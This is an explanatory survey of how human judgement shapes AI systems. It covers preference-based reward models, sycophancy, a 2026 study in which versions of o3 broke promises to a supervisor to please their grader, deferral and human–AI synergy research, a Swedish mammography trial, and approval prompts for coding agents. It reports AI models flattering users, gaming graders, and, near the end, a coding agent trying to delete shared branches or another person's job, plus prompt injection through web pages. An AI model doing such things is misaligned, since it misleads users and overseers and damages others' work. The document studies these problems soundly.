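The program played a game or moved a simulated robot, and the system cut these attempts into clips of one to two seconds. A contractor watched two clips and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare, usually within three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the reward model trained on the choices made so far, and the program trained to get higher scores from the reward model.

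Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than marks on a scale. To get from choices to scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians had introduced in 1952. If the reward model gives scores r_A and r_B to two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))]

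Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. Suppose the model scores one draft mammogram report at 2 and another at 1, which implies a 73% chance that a radiologist will prefer the first and a 27% chance that they will prefer the second. If the radiologist prefers the second, training moves the two scores closer together, and reverses their order if enough other choices support that. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 73% to 71% and stops a few mistaken choices from distorting the scores.

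The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer a draft to the alternatives, which may all have been poor.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, even though only the latter received the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game *Enduro*, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. It never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*, where short clips can be hard to interpret. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, though the researchers made those comparisons themselves.

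When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the program sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In *Pong*, it learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. As with robots trained with DAgger, people have to keep judging the new situations the learner gets into as it trains.

### Ranking a language model's answers

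GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different skill from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
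2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. This stage used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, training subtracted a penalty from the score if the model drifted too far from its starting point:

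reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the language model now gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to the ones that people ranked.

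Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT did not perform significantly better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

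The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and a second group who had supplied none agreed on about 77%. The reward model predicted the first group's choices 72% of the time and the second group's 70%, so it was about as good at predicting a rater's choice as another rater was. Most comparisons went to only one contractor, because using more would have cost more. Where contractors would have disagreed, the reward model therefore learned from whichever one judged the comparison.

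The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. This is some evidence that the model had learned more than particular contractors' preferences, although OpenAI had hired both groups. Ouyang and colleagues write that their method aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, and do not claim to have captured human values in general.

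### How approval produces flattery

A reward model only approximates human judgment, and reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they trained a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

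Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear, is the best-known result. For example, a doctor might ask whether a shadow is harmless and add that she thinks it is. Raters can see at once whether an answer agrees with her, but would need to do some work to check whether it is correct. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of otherwise equal pairs, and the correct one in only 55%, the Bradley-Terry formula makes agreeing worth ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points and being correct worth ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. A wrong answer that agrees with her then scores higher than a correct one that disagrees. Training makes higher-scoring answers more common, so a mild preference among raters can lead the model to agree with users regularly, even when they are wrong.

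In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked at real comparisons to see whether people preferred answers that agreed with the user. Whether an answer matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

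In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, because the model had become noticeably more flattering. The company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and that this had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the scores and the trials with users looked good, but some of those results came from the same kind of approval that had caused the problem.

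### Principles, rubrics and automatic checks

Developers have since moved much of the judging away from quick human comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of written principles. A model then picked which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these choices trained the reward model to recognise harmless answers. People still wrote the principles and compared answers for helpfulness.

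AI feedback is cheap, and people can inspect a written principle directly, unlike the tastes of 40 contractors. But one model's bias affects every comparison it makes, whereas some of the contractors' individual quirks cancel out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six models did tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. They also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a model that grades answers. A compromise is to have people correct the model's most doubtful judgements, as in *RLTHF*.

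In professional work, an ordinary rater can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. Developers therefore pay specialists to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model can use to grade any number of answers. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

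A radiologist's rubric for a draft report might give 5 points for stating where the mass is, 3 for recommending a biopsy, and −8 for calling the mass harmless. A draft that does only the first two scores 8/8. One that gives the location but calls the mass harmless scores −3/8, however confident and well written it is. Unlike a comparison, the rubric makes the radiologist's reasons explicit, and it applies them to every draft. *HealthBench* uses rubrics to test models, but developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training. Because a rubric leaves out whatever the expert didn't think of, a model trained this way may learn to mention everything on the list and neglect the rest.

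Supplying this kind of judgement has become an industry. Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals such as doctors, lawyers and bankers to write and grade material for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That works out to about 17,600 hours of work a day. Christiano and colleagues had estimated the labour cost of 5,000 comparisons at $36, based on the American minimum wage.

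A program can grade some answers by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it described in January 2025. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, without any person judging its answers. People still have to supply the problems, solutions and tests, and notice when code passes the tests without doing its job. For the version it released, DeepSeek went back to a reward model based on preferences to score general helpfulness, since no program can check whether advice is considerate.

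### Siding with the grader

Flattery doesn't work on a program that runs tests, but a model can still learn to aim at passing the tests instead of doing the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They use "grader" to mean the automated process that scores a model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that aims to do what the developers intend. The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards differ from what the developers intend.

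Researchers took versions of o3 from different points in one run of reinforcement learning and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The documents described what was rewarded but never how models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

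| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds, the scale of the Bradley-Terry scores. The 9% is the more informative figure, because the later version had broken its promise almost as often before it read any documents. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished.

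Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set parties other than the grader against each other, so it is unlikely that the later versions were simply more responsive to documents of any kind. But none of these versions had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, and the method measures behaviour only on the kinds of task it tests.

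This result means that people who review answers the model predicts will be graded may see good behaviour that depends on the grading. More training examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences earns the same reward as one that shares the developers' aims. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's newest model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect from continued training of this sort.

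### Judging what is worth doing

No program can check whether a research proposal is worth a year's work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. A language model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

The researchers themselves often disagreed at first. Counting only judgements they called strongly confident, they agreed an estimated 53% of the time before discussion and 68% afterwards. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

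The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, and the others scored lower, down to about 41%. Tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so these results are little evidence that any of the models shared the researchers' judgement. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

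The comparison favours people in one respect, because the 92 pairs are those on which researchers held clear and confident views. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model did little reasoning and could not search the web.

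*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses what researchers went on to do, rather than experts' stated preferences, to judge research proposals. Models read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the test compared with the papers the field published in 2026. The models were better at finding the directions researchers were pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its source gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no published paper, which suggests that these proposals were not simply original.

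Models have done much better at designing individual studies. The best model in *TasteVal* (2026) beat the expert baseline at designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions. This partly conflicts with *IdeaTaste*, where the concrete approach was the weak point. The reason may be that it is easier to improve on one scholar's design for a given question than to anticipate what a whole field will try next.

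## Dividing decisions between people and models, from 2018

A model that designs good studies but chooses weak questions could work well with a researcher who has the opposite strengths, as long as each does the part they are good at. Fitts's lists divided work this way, assigning each whole task to either a person or a machine. But when a person and a model can both do the same task, such as reading a mammogram, a hospital has to decide for each scan whose answer to use.

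Under deferral, either the software or the radiologist decides each scan, and the radiologist's answer is final on any scan the software passes to her. The hospital could instead collect both judgements on the same scan and merge them, usually by showing the radiologist the software's answer and letting her decide. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) treat these as separate problems in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. Deferral works if each scan goes to the right reader, whereas the success of merging depends on the radiologist knowing when to change her mind.

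### When to pass a case on

The simplest rule for deferral uses only the model's confidence. Deferring a case carries a fixed penalty c, and the model answers only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the scan software answers whenever its confidence is at least 90%. Researchers have studied such rules, now called rejection learning, since the 1950s.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that models which reject cases when unsure take no account of who receives them. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma and is often wrong about tumours without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer" and presented it at a conference in 2018.

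Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that makes the fewest errors when asking is free. With a cost of asking added, the model should pass case x to the person when

1 − maxⱼ P(j | x) > P(person is wrong | x) + c(x)

Here P(j | x) is the probability that answer j is correct, so the left side is the chance that the model's best answer is wrong. The right side is the chance that the person is wrong plus c(x), the penalty for asking, measured in errors. A penalty of 0.05 means the hospital would accept one extra error to avoid asking 20 questions.

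Suppose the software's confidence in its reading of a scan is 70%, so its expected error is 0.30, and consulting the radiologist adds a penalty of 0.05. If she gets 15% of such scans wrong, her total is 0.20 and she should read it. If the scan shows very dense tissue and she gets 35% of those wrong, her total is 0.40 and the software should keep it. A rule based on confidence alone would treat the two scans identically. At 97% confidence, the software should always keep the scan, because its expected error of 0.03 is smaller than the penalty for consulting even a perfect radiologist.

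### Training the model and the rule together

The hospital doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them from old scans for which it has both the correct answer and the radiologist's decision. Madras and colleagues trained the model and the deferral rule on such records by minimising

L = Σ [(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss + γ)]

For each case, s is 1 if the model passes it to the person and 0 if the model answers it, and γ is an optional penalty for asking. When a case is passed on, the person's error on it is added to the system's loss in place of the model's. The model therefore learns to pass on the cases that the person handles better. If the person were equally good at every case, the formula would reduce to ordinary rejection learning.

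Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants and of patients, using separate models with access to extra information to simulate the human decision-makers. To imitate an inconsistent judge, they reversed 30% of the simulated judge's predictions for younger defendants. This made the judge less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two still beat either alone, because the model mostly passed older defendants to the judge, who still handled those cases well.

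The simulation gave the judge an unrealistic advantage, however, because the extra information was whether the defendant had in fact committed another violent crime, which is part of what the judge was supposed to predict. The experiment is good evidence that the method can find and use a person's strengths, but it doesn't measure how large those strengths are in real judges.

Mozannar and Sontag found a simpler way to train the two together. They treat "pass" as one more possible answer, so software that chooses between "tumour" and "no tumour" has three outputs with probabilities that add up to 1. The loss for each training case is

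L = −log q(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(pass)

where q is the probability the model gives to an output. The first part rewards the model for the correct answer. The second rewards it for passing, but only on cases the person got right.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, each output becomes proportional to the chance that choosing it leads to the right answer. If a scan has a 70% chance of showing a tumour and the radiologist is right on 85% of such scans, those chances are 0.70 for "tumour", 0.30 for "no tumour" and 0.85 for "pass". Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives outputs of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46. "Pass" has the largest output, so the software passes the scan to the radiologist, as the rule requires when asking is free.

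Training the model together with the rule that decides who answers also helps when the model is small or has few examples, because the model can concentrate on the cases the person finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag compared this joint method with training one model to answer and another to predict whether the person will be right, then following whichever is more confident. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of ten categories, the joint method got 70.1% of test images right and the separate method 62.3%.

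The gain was smaller in a test that used crowd workers' labels for small photographs. The average worker was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the separate method and 96.3% for the joint method. The joint method passed 48% of the images to people and the separate method passed 21%, so the joint method needed more than twice as much human work to gain about one percentage point of accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of asking a person, which was zero in this test.

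Mozannar and Sontag also found that when they adapted Madras and colleagues' earlier loss to the photographs, the model learned never to pass an image to the person. It had almost memorised the training images, so its loss on them approached zero while the person's did not.

A system that divides decisions between a model and a person can be more biased than either alone. In a test of offensive-tweet detection, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The difference was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated expert, but it rose to 45 when the separate method divided the tweets between them. Fairness checks therefore need to test the combined system, not just its parts.

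All these methods learn from a person's past decisions, which may not match future ones. A radiologist who used to see every scan may perform differently when she sees only the hard ones, and her replacement may have different weaknesses. Researchers have started working on this problem, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

### When two judgements beat the better one

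Most medical software advises on every case and leaves the decision to the doctor. Synergy here means that the doctor and the AI together do better than either does alone, while augmentation means only that the doctor does better with the AI than without it.

Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 scans. A radiologist sees its answers and makes the final decision. She corrects six of its ten errors but overturns eight of its correct answers, so she gets 90 + 6 − 8 = 88 right. If she would have got 80 right by herself, the AI has helped her get eight more right. But the hospital would have made fewer errors by using the AI alone.

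The same 88 can be reached from her side. The AI's advice might have corrected nine of her errors and talked her out of one correct answer, which gives 80 + 9 − 1 = 88. Campagner and colleagues' condition for synergy requires both balances to be positive:

- The person repairs more of the AI's errors than the number of its correct answers she overturns (6 against 8 here, so this fails).
- The AI's advice corrects more of the person's errors than the number of her correct answers it talks her out of (9 against 1, so this holds).

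They call these Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. If the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree, the conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy. But a doctor sometimes abandons an answer that the AI shares, perhaps because a disagreement elsewhere made her reconsider. The general version therefore subtracts a penalty from both balances. The penalty is the cases in which both the person and the AI were right but the final answer was wrong, minus those in which both were wrong but the final answer was right.

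The theorem is little more than careful accounting, but it helps locate the problem when a person and a model perform poorly together. A radiologist may be ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice. These problems need different remedies, and researchers can't distinguish them from accuracy alone.

### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. They found synergy in three of the studies. The last two columns below are calculated from their published counts.

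| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 84% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 59% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 63% | 15% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 66% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 66% | 22% |
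| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 23% | 36% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 19% | 10% |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians using it made worse decisions than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". A strong AI can prevent synergy if people cannot pick out its errors. Campagner and colleagues call these errors "broken leg" cases, after psychologist Paul Meehl's term for a case where a person knows something decisive that a formula leaves out.

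Human review can make results worse, partly because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overturn by mistake. If the AI reads 98 of 100 scans correctly, a radiologist can correct at most two errors. If she corrects both but wrongly overturns three correct answers, the final score is 97, one lower than the AI's alone.

Campagner and colleagues report counts that suggest clinicians relied too little on a strong AI, though they also blame clinicians for relying on it too much. In all four studies without synergy, clinicians usually kept their wrong answers when the AI was right and seldom abandoned correct ones when it was wrong. In the knee study, 12 radiologists corrected 202 of the AI's errors but overturned 238 of its correct answers. Warning them against trusting the AI too much would probably have made this worse.

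The spinal study had the largest gain, about nine percentage points, because the orthopaedists and the AI were similarly accurate but made different mistakes, and the orthopaedists usually chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's when the two differed. The seven studies differ in task, participants and type of AI, and there are too few of them to tell which of these differences produced synergy.

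### What hundreds of experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) statistically combined the results of 106 experiments they found that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 comparisons on tasks from classifying images to writing.

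To combine accuracy, speed and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, S is the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group), and J corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate differences. With 40 participants, J is about 0.98.

People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If radiologists' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, radiologists with AI would score about 6.4 points higher than radiologists alone and about 2.3 points lower than the better of radiologists or AI alone.

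The results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), which matches the pattern in Campagner and colleagues' seven studies.

In one research project, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks, which used the same interface and pool of participants. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI managed alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, more than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

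The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed set of options, g was −0.27, and when they created something, such as a text or an image, it was 0.19. The second figure comes from only 34 comparisons and isn't reliably different from zero, though it is reliably higher than the first. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no clear difference on average.

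In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The meta-analysis therefore provides good evidence about AI as an adviser but little about other ways of dividing the work. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor of results in any particular hospital or office.

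### The automated update

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In October 2026, the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI, such as language models. They had AI agents search for papers, decide which qualified, and extract and combine the numbers. The system repeats this on a schedule, so the results change as new experiments appear. By 26 October, the agents had screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons.

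| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better party | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons with the better party | 370 | 171 |

The two analyses share few papers, so their similar results are fairly strong evidence that the problem persisted with generative AI. But only 54 of the experiments tested the AI alone, compared with 451 that tested people with and without it. Most researchers therefore cannot tell whether the person improved on the AI's performance alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments also reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

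Dividing a task into parts for people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis, and crowd workers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas for new experiments, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using more skilled participants.

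The automated method also has weaknesses. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company recheck another 30. The second model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but two models can share a misunderstanding, and 30 papers are too few to detect rare errors. Peer review also takes time, so published experiments mostly test models that newer ones have since surpassed. If AI's lead over people on these tasks has grown, the 2024 results suggest that synergy has become harder to achieve.

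### Giving people a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues think the 2024 figures are too pessimistic. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first published online in December 2025), they reanalysed the 74 papers and recorded whether participants could have learned when to trust the AI. Participants usually couldn't, because a typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on which answers were right.

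Only ten papers included conditions with feedback, which supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. Measured against the better of the human or AI alone, g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, and neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust.

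None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. The 0.30 figure also comes from only 24 comparisons. But their criticism of the earlier experiments holds whatever the size of the effect, because nobody can learn a colleague's weaknesses from 30 cases without finding out who was right.

Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the jobs where it would matter most. A radiologist who dismisses a faint shadow may not learn for two years that it was cancer, or may never learn. A hospital could instead have her practise on old scans with known outcomes, including some the AI got wrong. Campagner and colleagues recommend this kind of training, and suggest that the software should sometimes withhold its advice when the risk of misleading people is high.

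### How radiologists weigh the advice

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake to the one in the knee study and follow an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

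The timing of the advice may explain part of the contrast. The knee radiologists had given an answer before they saw the advice, while those reading mammograms saw it at the start. Asking for a judgement first protects people from being misled, but it can also make them defend their first answer. The two experiments differed in too many other ways to show how much the timing contributed.

Also in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues compared how radiologists used AI predictions for chest X-rays with the best possible use of the same information. The predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, although information about the patient's history did. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though the predictions and their own judgment were partly based on the same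 features of the image.

The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI advice. A program can also combine judgements that the two have formed separately. Berger and colleagues note that such statistical combinations often achieve synergy, which suggests that the problem is more how people use advice than a lack of useful information.

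### Choosing how many radiologists read a scan

Breast screening offers another way to divide the work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. Most women who attend screening don't have cancer, so the second reader often just confirms that a scan is normal.

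Sweden's MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed a second reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

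About 90% of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% cut, which is close to the measured 44% fall in workload.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
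| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. They include cancers that the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later. The researchers wanted to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the other group had 93, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim because the upper limit of that interval was below 1.20.

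The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline states that it does. The confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports the 12% difference as a benefit. It reports larger falls in aggressive and invasive cancers, but these groups are smaller and the evidence for those falls is even weaker.

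The rise in sensitivity is better supported, and it comes mainly from the extra cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within the following two years. Lund University describes them as mostly small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early may well save some lives. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would be a drawback of the method, but two years of follow-up is not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

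Detection has also risen in other countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce the method. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported in November on another large trial.

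MASAI succeeded where many advice experiments failed, but its test was easier to pass. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, so it is evidence of augmentation with a much smaller workload. It could not test for synergy because no group relied on AI alone. The trial also introduced the risk scores and the marks on the images together, so the better detection could come from sending risky scans to two radiologists, from pointing out suspicious areas, or from both.

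Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer, which counted as no worse under the study's criteria. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan with a high enough AI score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This kept the radiologists' judgements separate from the AI's until the discussion, but it saved no reading time.

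If AI alone finds nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, hospitals will eventually ask what a radiologist adds on the 90% of scans that the software rates as lower risk and only one radiologist reads. She may catch cancers that the software missed or prevent unnecessary recalls, but she may also look less carefully because she knows the scan did not get the highest risk score. Measuring her contribution would require a trial that compares those scans with and without a radiologist, which MASAI did not do.

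## Checking and approving what AI does, from 2023

Supervising an AI agent is less orderly than breast screening, where a radiologist looks at one scan at a time and answers the same question about each. A coding agent may run hundreds of different commands in an afternoon, and its user has to judge the risky ones while trying to do other work.

Auto-GPT, an experimental agent released in 2023, asked users to authorise every command unless they approved several in advance or turned the questions off. Later coding agents for professional programmers worked the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked by default before it changed a file or ran a command. These requests, called approval prompts, keep the user in the loop because the agent waits for an answer, but the user can answer with a single click.

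### What a reviewer has to know

Some of the requests are hard to judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, describes a user who told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some on the user's computer and some on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern.

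The prompt for that command would show a line of code that seems to do what the user asked. To see the problem, the user has to notice that the command affects the shared server, know which branches match the pattern, and remember whether a colleague still needs one of them. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's. A command may also have nothing to do with the user's request because an attacker hid instructions in a web page the agent read, which is called prompt injection.

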